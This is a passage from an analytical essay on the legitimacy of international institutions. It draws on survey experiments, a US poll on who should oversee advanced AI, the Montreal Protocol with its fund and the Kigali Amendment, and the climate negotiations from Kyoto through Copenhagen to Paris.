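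The conjoint experiment did find some resistance to powerful organisations. Confidence was about 0.2 points lower on a nine-point scale when an organisation had "extensive" rather than "limited" power over its members, while "some" power made no difference. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier result, because a phrase like "extensive power" may worry people more than a description of a voting procedure. The effect was also small, and other features mattered more.

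| Change in the organisation's description | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens have a say, instead of only powerful countries | +0.554 | +0.634 |
| Information about its decision-making is public, instead of confidential | +0.457 | +0.457 |
| Its decisions benefit all countries equally, instead of some more than others | +0.316 | +0.374 |
| Its decisions solve most important problems, instead of few | +0.293 | +0.393 |
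| It has extensive power over members, instead of limited power | −0.221 | −0.182 |
| It promotes free trade, instead of peace and security | −0.177 | −0.401 |

These figures allow a rough test of whether good results can make up for a narrow process. An organisation in which only powerful countries have a say scores 0.55 points lower among Americans and 0.63 lower among Germans than one in which citizens have a say. Solving most important problems instead of few would recover 0.29 and 0.39 points, a little over half the loss. Benefiting all countries equally would add another 0.32 and 0.37 points, bringing the total gain slightly above the loss in both countries.

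The sum is valid only if each effect stays the same when combined with the others. If so, it counts somewhat against Keohane's claim that output legitimacy depends on input legitimacy. It also suggests that a coalition of powerful states needs to share the benefits as well as solve the problem. However, Germany and the United States are both powerful, and their citizens may forgive an arrangement that favours powerful countries more readily than Kenyans or Indonesians would. The estimates also exclude people who failed an attention check, about a third of the Americans and nearly half of the Germans.

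The comparison in the table doesn't quite match the choice between a universal forum and a coalition either. A universal forum gives every government a say, but a government may not speak for its citizens. The experiment also included the option "All countries have an equal say", but Dellmuth and Tallberg highlight the result for citizens. A coalition could also involve citizens, for instance through civil society groups. Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer, cited by Dellmuth and colleagues, found that people consider global environmental governance more legitimate when such groups take part.

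### When a club admits new members

If a coalition starts small, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended, its founders might worry that their own voters would object to later members. In *Making the Club Stronger*, Ferry, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for such a backlash in the European Union, where some countries adopt the euro or join the Schengen area years after joining the Union. Schengen countries have largely abolished border checks between them.

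In December 2023, researchers ran an experiment with 1,104 Italians. Some read that Croatia had just adopted the euro or joined Schengen, and the others read about diet. Everyone then responded to five statements about the EU, such as that it was necessary and that it should continue to make decisions. News of Croatia's entry raised the EU's score by a modest 16 to 18 percent of a standard deviation. A second experiment with 1,374 Italians in March 2025, using news about Croatia or Bulgaria joining Schengen, found no significant change. Telling people about the strict entry requirements had no significant effect either.

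In an August 2025 survey of 1,119 people in Switzerland, which is in Schengen but not in the EU, the EU's score rose significantly only when respondents read about Croatia's entry together with a passage on American tariffs and doubts about the United States as a partner. Among 3,418 Germans surveyed the same month, news of enlargement alone had no significant effect. The score rose by about 4 percent when respondents also learned about the entry requirements, but this increase was significant only by a looser standard than researchers usually apply. Germans who read about Sweden joining NATO likewise rated NATO significantly higher only when they also read the passage about the United States.

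Ferry and colleagues conclude that enlargement can strengthen legitimacy when newcomers must meet conditions or when members face an outside threat. Their results only partly support this, because what strengthened legitimacy in one country often failed to do so in another. The stronger finding is that news of enlargement did not significantly reduce the EU's legitimacy in any country studied. Some respondents did raise a concern familiar from theories of breadth and depth. One wrote, "More countries is a problem if they have to vote unanimously."

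Founders who admit qualified states one at a time therefore seem unlikely to lose support at home. Ferry and colleagues acknowledge that the finding may not extend to bodies that nearly every state has joined, since few people would notice one more member of the UN.

Nor does it show how people in excluded countries view a club. Jonas Gahr Støre, a former Norwegian foreign minister, complained in 2010 that the G20, which brings together large economies, was "a self-appointed group" whose composition the major powers had determined. Dellmuth and Tallberg quote this as a typical attack on an organisation's procedures. A direct test would describe the same treaty to everyone, tell half of them that all states had negotiated it and the other half that twenty had, and include people from countries that the twenty left out. None of the experiments described here did this. Even the Swiss respondents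 were not complete outsiders, since their country belongs to Schengen and has signed more than a hundred agreements with the EU.

### Support for cooperation in developing countries

Opinion polls cover more developing countries than the experiments do, but they cannot separate causes in the same way. According to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025), 55 percent of people worldwide want their country to work with others on global problems, even if that requires a compromise on "some national interests". Support was higher in sub-Saharan Africa, at 68 percent, with Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa all at 70 percent or slightly above. It was highest in India, at 81 percent. These answers suggest that people in several large developing countries are more willing to accept international obligations than people elsewhere.

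People can be willing to cooperate internationally without trusting the UN. In a survey of 45,658 people in 37 countries, the Pew Research Center found that more people viewed the UN unfavourably than favourably in Pakistan, Turkey, Greece, Japan, Israel, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. Views were mixed in Mexico, Chile and Argentina. Here too, results may matter more than membership. Dellmuth and colleagues summarise research by Martin Edwards, who found that people in developing countries judged the World Trade Organization, the IMF and the World Bank mainly by what they thought these bodies did for their country's economy. A government in the Global South might therefore find it easier to defend a treaty that brought investment or technology than one whose main merit was that the country's own diplomats had helped write it.

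Attitudes can also change faster than states negotiate, so public support at the end of talks may differ greatly from support at the start. Until recently, the organisation Global Nation had found declining agreement with three statements about international cooperation, including one on whether people want their country to answer to a wider system of rules. Global Nation's *At its darkest hour is internationalism back* (2026) reports a sharp reversal, with agreement rising on all three in the vast majority of countries.

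Polls of this kind don't measure how much respondents would give up. Someone who accepts a compromise on "some national interests" may refuse once a treaty names the interest. Public support also doesn't determine whether a country joins, because governments make that decision. In 2025, 57 percent of Americans had a positive view of the UN, according to a poll that Ferry and colleagues cite. They also note that the second Trump administration withdrew the United States from the UN Human Rights Council and the World Health Organization.

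Most research on the legitimacy of international bodies has studied ordinary citizens, although ministers and legislators ratify treaties and carry them out. Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk (2024) point out in *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?* that international organisations can seldom force states to comply. They therefore depend on the willingness of ministers and legislators to act. A rise of half a point in public confidence might make ratification easier to defend in parliament, but nobody can say how many ratifications it would produce.

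### Who should manage advanced AI

In March and April 2025, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle surveyed 2,000 US adults through the RAND Corporation's national panel for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026). They asked how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 78 percent answered six or higher and 48 percent answered ten.

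The respondents agreed much less about who should be in charge. They were asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI, and could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or none of the above. The most common answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat this as a sign that people had not yet formed an opinion, which may be right for many of them. But someone who distrusted every institution on the list would have given the same answer, and a treaty body would find it harder to win that person's trust.

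Among those who did choose an institution, more than half picked either a multinational or a public-private partnership. This is surprising because 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or higher, and just as many rated their concern about China leading that highly. Many Americans evidently see AI as a national contest but would still trust a partnership to run it.

In a survey by Sargent and colleagues, respondents had about 23 percent higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" for each additional point of importance they gave to monitoring. For each additional point of concern about Chinese leadership, they had about 14 percent higher odds of choosing the US government and 11 percent higher odds of choosing private firms. Sargent and colleagues infer that the United States may need to ease its rivalry with China before its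 public accepts control by non-American institutions. The results are correlations from a single survey, so they can't show that less rivalry would change anyone's mind.

The survey's wording makes it less useful for choosing a forum. A "multinational partnership" could be a UN agency open to every state or a group of five allies, and respondents may have pictured either. The question was also about managing and operating AI systems, whereas a binding limit would mostly require states to restrict what companies do. People might trust different bodies for these two tasks.

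A clearer question would be whether the UN, a coalition or each national government should set the limits. Pollsters would need to put it to people in the countries that a coalition might leave out, and they can reach many of them. Focaldata's *Public support for principles of international cooperation across 34 countries* (2026) surveyed 35,339 people in July and August of that year, including people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, India and Indonesia.

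## The Montreal Protocol: lighter duties for developing countries and universal membership

Twenty-four states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer in September 1987. It had 60 parties by June 1990 and more than 70 a year later. It now has 198, including every member of the United Nations. The treaty's demands became stricter as its membership grew. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, reported in November 2026 that the parties had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

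The substances include chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the stratospheric ozone that absorbs harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1985, governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to protect the ozone layer but set no targets. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica soon afterwards, and governments turned to negotiating limits.

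### Terms set by the largest consumers

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) ran the negotiations and any government could attend, but a few industrial countries had most of the bargaining power. Pfluger (2010) reports in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* that developed countries consumed 88 percent of CFCs with less than a quarter of the world's population. That is more than twenty times as much per person as in developing countries. A treaty would have done almost nothing without the large consumers, which could remove most of the problem through a treaty among themselves, at least for a while.

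The rule for entry into force, in Article 16, reflected this. It required at least eleven ratifications, from parties that together accounted for at least two thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. The treaty therefore defined the essential parties by their consumption and did not name them. It met both conditions in time to take effect in January 1989.

The founders also adjusted the rules to suit themselves. One clause in the treaty text kept by the University of Minnesota let a country count, within limits, the output of factories it was still building. Another let members of a regional bloc meet their consumption limits jointly, which suited the European Community.

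### Ten more years for developing countries

The 1987 treaty required parties to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it. Equal percentage cuts would have held developing countries to a small fraction of what rich ones used, when many people in poor countries were hoping to buy a first refrigerator. The original text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* let a developing country delay each step by ten years "to meet its basic domestic needs" if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person and stayed below that level.

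These are differentiated obligations: lighter, later or subsidised duties for some parties within one treaty. The usual justification is the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which governments wrote into the Rio Declaration in 1992. Under this principle, all states share a duty to protect the global environment but owe different contributions, because they did different amounts of damage and have different means to repair it. The principle doesn't specify how large the difference should be or how long it should last. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries more time to reach the same limits, whereas the Kyoto Protocol on climate later set binding targets only for richer countries. A limit on frontier AI could also differentiate duties, though on different grounds.

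The delay was generous in that its ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person would have allowed China, with about 1.1 billion people, some 330,000 tonnes a year. That was more than a third of annual world output in the early 1970s, which was about 900,000 tonnes. But some developing countries resented the ceiling. At the parties' 1990 meeting in London, one delegate complained that developing countries had to stay 70 percent below the developed countries' level under the treaty, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). Another said that his country fell awkwardly between the two sets of rules because of its consumption per person.

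### A ban on trade with outsiders

Article 4 penalized countries that stayed out by restricting their trade with parties. As amended in London, it required parties to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-parties from January 1990 and exports to them from January 1993. Parties also had to draw up a list of products containing these chemicals and stop importing the listed products from non-parties. They then had to consider restricting goods made with the chemicals but not containing them.

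The ban limited leakage, since a company could not move its CFC factory to a non-party and sell the output back to members. It also gave other countries a reason to join. By 1990 the parties accounted for over 90 percent of production and consumption, so a non-party that needed CFCs would soon have few places left to buy them.

In principle, a country could stay out of the treaty without penalty if it met the treaty's limits. The 1987 text (printed in East Germany's official gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989) let parties keep importing from a non-party that they found to be in full compliance. But a non-party had to comply with Article 2, which contained the schedule for developed countries. To use the exemption, India would therefore have had to cut as fast as the United States, although it would have had ten more years if it joined.

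### What China and India held out for

Neither China nor India joined on these terms. They used only a small share of the world's CFCs in the late 1980s, but the treaty's success was coming to depend on them. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. Pfluger cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double CFC production from its 1986 level even if all four obeyed the treaty.

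China and India both argued that rich countries had caused the problem and should pay to solve it. China wanted them to finance a fund in full and to supply developing countries with substitutes "free of charge". India feared becoming dependent on chemicals that only foreign companies could make, and some Indians called the treaty green imperialism. Two thirds of India's users of ozone-depleting chemicals were small or informal businesses, and officials did not know how to find them all.

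The parties met in London in June 1990 to revise the treaty. The official report lists as attending 54 parties and 42 states that had not joined, including China and India. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, told the meeting that a hundred UN members had still not joined, and that two of them had more than a third of the world's people. He said there could be "no meaningful Protocol" without full agreement on incentives for such countries.

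The most important result was the Multilateral Fund. Developed countries would pay into it, on top of their existing aid, and it would meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance. An incremental cost is the extra money a country spends because of the treaty. For example, if a refrigerator factory would have bought new equipment anyway, the fund pays only the extra cost of the CFC-free version. The parties' list of such costs included converting factories, closing them early, buying patents and retraining workers.

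The fund started with $160 million for 1991–93, and this could rise by up to $80 million as more countries joined. The United States was to pay a quarter of the initial sum, or $13.3 million a year. Britain offered at least $9 million in all, and $15 million if other major consumers joined.

Developing countries also gained an equal say in how the fund spent its money. Its Executive Committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries, and each group chooses its own members. If the committee cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority in each group. Neither donors nor recipients can therefore outvote the other group, whereas donors can outvote recipients at the World Bank.

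Another change tied developing countries' duties to the promised help. A developing country that could not comply because money or technology had not arrived could now report this to the Secretariat. Other parties could not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they had met to consider the case.

India got less than it wanted on technology. Governments promised to take "every practicable step" to transfer substitutes on fair and most favourable terms, but private companies owned most of the patents. Maneka Gandhi, India's minister of state for the environment, told the Rajya Sabha (1990), the upper house of parliament, that developed and developing countries had disagreed over how to transfer technology and pay for it.

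After the parties adopted the text, the Indian delegate said that the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries and that the new version met many of their concerns. She said she would recommend it to her government, and the Chinese delegate said the same. A year later, China announced that it would accede and the parties raised the fund to $200 million, a minister told the British parliament (Hansard, 1991). India acceded to the treaty and the London Amendment together on 19 June 1992, according to the Ozone Secretariat's country page. In 1999, the Executive Committee agreed to the largest payments, $150 million to China and $82 million to India, to shut down their CFC production in stages.

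### Why they joined

The ten-year delay cannot have been enough to bring in China and India, because the treaty had offered it since 1987. It may have been enough for others. The London report lists 23 developing countries, including Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and Egypt, that were already parties and owed nothing to the new fund. Some may have joined because they expected money, since talks about funding had already begun, but most used so few CFCs that they gave up little by joining.

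The 1987 text also contained the trade ban, and China and India were still outside the treaty when its ban on imports from non-parties took effect. The ban seems to have affected the two countries differently. Pfluger writes that Chinese refrigerator makers exported a lot and wanted to keep their markets, so they had reason to switch even without a subsidy. Chinese foam makers sold mostly at home and switched because the fund paid them to. India had only begun to open its economy and saw less to gain from exports. Its scientists and businesses showed little enthusiasm, and Pfluger concludes that India ratified because that was the best way to get the aid and avoid the sanctions.

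The fund best explains why the two countries joined when they did, because it was the main thing that changed between their refusal and their acceptance. The trade ban probably explains why they settled for what the donors offered, since without it they could have kept building factories while they held out for more money. But the London meeting changed the aid, the voting rules and the trade ban all at once, so the timing cannot show how either country would have responded to any one of these changes alone.

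The threat of a trade ban somewhat weakens the claim that small importers joined by real consent. It weakens that claim less for China and India, which refused an earlier text, helped rewrite it and joined after winning much of what they had asked for. Their main complaint was that the rules were unfair, and the equal committee and the conditional duties addressed that more directly than the money did.

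### Tighter limits by majority vote

The treaty could become stricter over time because its parties do not have to ratify every change. Under Article 2(9), they can "adjust" the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. They must first seek consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority of those voting can adopt the change. It then binds every party, including those that voted against it. A state accepts this procedure when it joins.

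Under the 1987 rule, a two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which favoured the industrial countries. The London Amendment replaced this consumption test with a requirement for separate majorities of developing and other parties. The change mattered to any country deciding whether to join, because it would be bound by votes it might lose.

Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The UN's handbook on the Protocol records that the parties used both adjustments and amendments at their second and fourth meetings. In London, they agreed by consensus to adjust the CFC schedule from a 50 percent cut to a complete phase-out by 2000, and to amend the treaty to cover carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. Several governments wanted to go faster and declared that they would end their own use of CFCs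 by 1997. They formed a like-minded coalition inside the universal forum without delaying the agreement.

Developing countries did not automatically have to match the faster schedule. A later adjustment (text held by the University of Oregon) confirmed that they could follow the London limits on CFCs and halons with a ten-year delay, so their deadline for CFCs was 2010.

### Money and results

The donors did not always pay on time. France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands were behind with their contributions at the 1992 meeting in Copenhagen and unwilling to pledge more, according to Down To Earth's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*. Developing countries were asking for about $500 million for the next three years and eventually got it, as the Multilateral Fund lists a budget of $510 million for 1994–96. Later three-year budgets stayed between $450 million and $573 million until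 2024–26, when the budget rose to $965 million. By June 2026, the fund had allocated $4.5 billion to developing countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. That averages about $130 million a year over 35 years for all developing countries combined.

The promise on technology worked less well, though India stayed in the treaty. India Environment Portal's *Monkeying with money* describes foreign companies that would share know-how with Indian firms only in return for a majority stake. Ten years after the treaty, an Indian organisation wrote in Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement* that technology transfer was largely "a non-starter". It also found that the fund's rules shut out some small businesses, such as aerosol fillers that wanted to switch to hydrocarbons but could not afford the safety measures.

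The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere. If current policies continue, it should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Those dates come from the 2022 scientific assessment. The next assessment's full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

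The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because of an unusually strong polar vortex. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. One of the scientists involved estimated that the 2026 hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the atmosphere still held as much ozone-depleting chemical as it did in 2000.

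An exemption in the treaty may delay the ozone layer's recovery. Parties do not have to limit ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 3.6 percent escapes and found that this use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, as Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports. At current rates, the emissions could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

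### Was it an easy problem?

Pfluger doubts that other treaties can copy the Montreal Protocol. He argues that it worked because negotiators could define the payments clearly, afford them and back them with a credible threat of sanctions, and that few other problems meet all three conditions. Critics of the comparison usually add that CFCs had few producers and ready substitutes, and that the benefits of acting were very large.

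The small number of producers helped at the start. A treaty among a few dozen countries could cover most of the world's consumption, and customs officers could look for a short list of chemicals. But the number of producers could grow. CFC factories were simple enough that China had twelve by 1989, and without the London deal there would presumably have been many more.

The point about substitutes is only half right, because the treaty helped to create them. Some delegates in London reported that deadlines encouraged industry to look for replacements. Companies had much less reason to develop a more expensive chemical while the old one was legal everywhere. Still, chemists found replacements quickly and the cost of switching was modest, which no deadline could have guaranteed.

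The size of the benefits is the strongest part of the objection. The American government estimated at the time that the gains to the United States, mostly from avoided skin cancer, would far exceed the cost of its cuts. Such a country has much less temptation to free-ride than the countries in Barrett's and Harstad's models, and it can pay others to join and still gain overall. Few donors would pay others to join if the cost were a hundred times larger or the benefits went mainly to someone else.

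So the case supports Gilligan's argument that a treaty can require less of some states without requiring less of all, and it shows that a text written largely by a few powerful countries can become acceptable to the rest if they get to renegotiate it. It is much weaker evidence that aid and trade restrictions would achieve this where compliance is expensive. The donors seem to have recognized the difference, since one major contributor said in London that the fund should not be a precedent for other issues, and under the amendment the fund is without prejudice to them.

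### Different timetables for HFCs

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 later tested the same approach on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which many companies had adopted in place of CFCs. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and their use was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year. Down To Earth's *Montreal Protocol* reported from one of the parties' meetings that India at first opposed even discussing HFCs under the Protocol. A commentary in The Hindu argued that an ozone treaty was the wrong place to regulate them, and that the West had made the same promises of aid when negotiating the original treaty.

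This time, China and India, the two largest HFC producers, ended decades of collaboration and split the developing countries between them, according to Shiming Yang. Negotiators responded by creating two groups of developing countries, a larger one that includes China and another that includes India, Pakistan, Iran and several Gulf states. Yang calls the amendment one of the first global environmental agreements to differentiate duties among developing countries. Developed countries also fall into two groups, which differ in their early steps.

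| Group | First limits | Final cut in HFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | From 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| China and most developing countries | From 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Gulf states and others | From 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

India's group also measures its cuts from a later period, 2024–26 instead of 2020–22, so its members could keep increasing their use of the chemicals for longer before the limits applied. The tiers do not follow wealth. Qatar and Kuwait have more time than much poorer African countries, partly because air conditioners work less well with some substitutes in extreme heat and partly because the two countries bargained for it.

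By October 2026, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). India did so in 2021. These ratifications help show whether states join because of the trade ban, since parties need not stop trading HFCs with non-parties until 2033. Most states joined many years before the ban would affect them, though some may have been anticipating it. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Secretariat projects that the amendment will avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100.

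The Kigali Amendment was a harder case than the CFC phase-out because its benefits are spread across the whole climate problem, so each donor gains less from paying. In other ways it was no harder, since it dealt with a similar industry, substitutes existed for many uses, and the parties already had a working fund and decades of experience with each other.

Some countries may be struggling to meet their HFC limits. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, told the fund's Executive Committee that 14 of 122 countries with data for 2023 or 2024 had used more HFCs than their baseline allowed (EIA, 2025). Some of those figures may predate the first limits, and the Secretariat says almost all parties have met their initial targets.

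Money may be a bigger problem. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the November negotiations that the treaty's expert panel estimated developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–29. The parties agreed on $695 million, which is 41 to 57 percent of the estimated need. Only $360 million of this is new money, and the rest is the fund's unspent balance. The Secretariat calls the package adequate, and the unspent balance suggests that a lack of money was not the only thing delaying projects. India's group reaches its first limits in 2028, midway through the funding period.

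## Climate: Kyoto, the small-group deal at Copenhagen, and Paris

Governments have negotiated on climate change since 1992 under one treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. Almost every state belongs to it, and the parties hold a conference, or COP, nearly every year. The convention left open who should cut emissions and by how much. Governments have tried three answers, in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the Copenhagen Accord of 2009 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. The forum and most of the participants stayed the same, so the three are easier to compare than treaties on different problems.

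The parties decide by consensus, partly because they have never agreed on a voting rule. Their draft rules of procedure include one, but they have applied the draft without it since the first COP, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009). Papua New Guinea proposed a two-thirds majority rule at Copenhagen. Other states objected, which blocked the proposal because adopting it required consensus.

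### Kyoto's list of countries

Annex I of the convention lists the countries that counted as industrialised in 1992, including Russia and other former communist states. At Kyoto, these countries agreed to bring their combined emissions of six greenhouse gases to an average of 5.2 percent below 1990 levels in 2008–2012, with a separate target for each country. Developing countries could join the treaty without a target. They had emitted much less in the past, and governments had agreed before the talks that Kyoto would give developing countries no new commitments.

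Unlike the Montreal Protocol, Kyoto set no date for developing countries' limits to begin. The list also became outdated. South Korea, Singapore and Saudi Arabia were not on it, and the parties could add a country only with its consent. Malta asked to join, and the parties approved its request at Copenhagen, but few others volunteered.

The United States, then the largest emitter, never ratified Kyoto. Five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution opposing any treaty that would limit American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries in the same period. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

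The US refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol nearly stopped it from taking effect. The treaty needed 55 ratifications, including industrialized countries that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 percent, so the other industrialized countries had 64 percent between them. Without Russia's 17 percent, they would have had only 47, so Russia could bargain over its ratification until late 2004. The protocol took effect in February 2005 and had 192 parties by 2010, but most of them had no emissions target.

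Emissions outside the list grew quickly. Suppose the listed countries emit 60 units out of 100 and cut them by 5 percent, which saves 3 units. If emissions elsewhere grow by 4 percent a year, the other 40 units become more than 43 within two years, which cancels the saving. Worldwide emissions grew by 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2016, or about 55 percent in total, according to UNEP figures in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Some of the growth was leakage, as factories moved to countries without targets, but China and India were industrialising and would have emitted much more anyway.

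The listed countries that stayed in the treaty mostly met their targets, but this record overstates their efforts. Industry in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed after 1990, so several countries were far below their limits before they acted to cut emissions. Downs and colleagues had warned about compliance records like this. Canada, which was on course to miss its target by a wide margin, withdrew.

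By 2009, developing countries wanted the listed countries to accept a second round of deeper cuts. The listed countries replied that further targets made little sense unless the United States and the large developing countries also acted. Both sides had a point, and an agreement that satisfied one would have been hard for the other to accept.

### Five leaders and a text at Copenhagen

Governments had set the Copenhagen conference of December 2009 as their deadline for settling this. After two years of talks, the main negotiating text was nearly 200 pages long, with thousands of brackets marking disagreement. Denmark, which presided, tried to introduce its own texts. Many developing countries objected that only texts written by the parties should count, and the argument took up most of a day.

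About 115 heads of state and government came for the end of the Copenhagen conference. Between 25 and 30 countries, including representatives of the main regional groups, worked on a short political agreement. On the last evening, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled its core among themselves. One of the hardest points was how other governments would check what developing countries were doing. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the resulting phrase, "international consultations and analysis", was reportedly a compromise between the United States and China.

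The Copenhagen Accord set a goal of keeping warming below 2°C. Developed countries would choose their own emission targets for 2020, and developing countries would list the actions they planned. The appendices for these pledges were blank tables. Developed countries also promised close to $30 billion for 2010–2012 and set a goal of raising $100 billion a year by 2020. The text included no date for global emissions to peak and no binding cuts.

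President Obama announced the deal and flew home before the full conference had seen it, and many delegates first read about it on the internet. The Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, opened the closing session at three in the morning and gave delegates an hour to read the text and decide.

Tuvalu's delegate said that announcing a deal before bringing it to the parties was disrespectful to the UN system. He also objected that the text lacked a scientific basis and did not guarantee that Kyoto would continue. Bolivia complained about having sixty minutes to decide on the lives of millions, and later asked for a warming limit of 1°C and far deeper emissions cuts. Venezuela pointed out that only 25 of 192 countries had prepared the text, without a mandate from the parties. Nicaragua wanted the conference to treat the text as a submission from the countries that wrote it. Sudan's delegate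 objected mainly to the 2°C goal, which he said amounted to asking Africa to "sign an incineration pact".

Most delegations wanted to adopt the Accord, including those speaking for the small island states, the African Group and the least developed countries. Grenada, speaking for the islands, listed many of the countries that had taken part and called the process "sincere and legitimate". China's premier had helped settle the text, but its delegate questioned what it would mean to associate with an accord that a "very small group" had negotiated.

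Adopting the Accord required consensus, so "five or six" objectors, by the American count, were enough to block it. Britain proposed adopting it anyway and recording who disagreed, but Rasmussen said UN practice did not allow this. After informal talks, the conference agreed to "take note" of the Accord, acknowledging that the document existed without making it a decision of the parties. Governments that supported it could add their names. Taking note of the Accord without adopting it left the legal basis for the promised money uncertain, which hurt some of the countries that most needed it.

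### The same contents at Cancún

Within a year, more than 140 countries had backed the Accord and more than 80 had supplied information on their targets or other actions, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2010). Mexico, the next host, held preparatory meetings open to all interested governments. At Cancún, it paired ministers from rich and poor countries to work on the main disputes and reported to everyone in regular open sessions.

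At Cancún, the conference then adopted much of what it had only noted at Copenhagen. The Hindu's *Mix of optimism, consensus and compromise at Cancun* reports that the Cancún Agreements put the Accord's provisions on cutting emissions into a UN framework and included decisions on a Green Climate Fund, technology and forests. Delegates gave the result a standing ovation.

Bolivia still objected. Its ambassador, Pablo Solón, said the text would allow 4°C of warming, Climate Action reported. He also said there was no consensus because Bolivia rejected the decision. According to notes in the Green Party of Canada's *Bolivia takes the floor. We cannot violate the rules we have agreed*, he added that even the president at Copenhagen had not dared to gavel a decision through. Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican foreign minister who chaired the conference, replied that consensus "does not mean unanimity"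 and declared the text adopted.

Most diplomats understand consensus to mean that no country formally objects, so Bolivia was right about the rule. Denmark had kept to that rule and failed to get the agreement adopted, but delegates applauded when Mexico stretched it. Most of them evidently cared more about having been able to take part than about whether the chair applied the rule strictly.

A year after Copenhagen, governments disagreed about whether the objectors there had disliked the text or how a few leaders had produced it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 29 November 2010* (2010) records Papua New Guinea calling Copenhagen a procedural failure, meaning that a few states could block the rest. Bolivia answered that consensus had not been the problem, and that the organisers had failed to respect the multilateral process.

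For most objectors it was both. The Maldives and Tuvalu are both low-lying island states that wanted a limit of 1.5°C. But the Maldives, which had been in the negotiating group, asked the conference to adopt the text, while Tuvalu refused it. This suggests taking part made a disappointing result easier to accept, although Denmark may also have invited governments that were already more willing to compromise.

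Cancún supports the same conclusion, since similar terms passed with one objector after a more open process. But it isn't a clean test, because the text had grown and governments had had a year to get used to the idea. They also had financial reasons to stop objecting. Senegal had argued at Copenhagen that countries rejecting the Accord should not receive money under it, and in 2010 the United States withheld climate aid from Bolivia and Ecuador, which had both opposed it. Bolivia's position was the most consistent, because it disliked the substance in both years and an open process did not change its mind.

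### Paris: everyone joins and chooses a pledge

The Paris Agreement of 2015 made the Copenhagen Accord's system of self-chosen pledges the basis of a universal treaty. Each party must submit a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, prepare a new one every five years, and report on its progress. But each party decides what to pledge and is not legally required to achieve it. The agreement largely dropped Kyoto's division between listed and unlisted countries. Because its legal duties were light, President Obama could join without asking the Senate.

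This solved the problem of participation almost completely. The agreement had 195 parties, counting the European Union, before the United States left for the second time. The first Trump administration withdrew in 2020, and President Biden rejoined a few months later. The second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, and an American exit from the convention itself is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). The treaty has kept nearly every state in the world but lost one of its essential parties. Other governments did not follow the Americans out, though staying in is easy when each state sets its own obligations.

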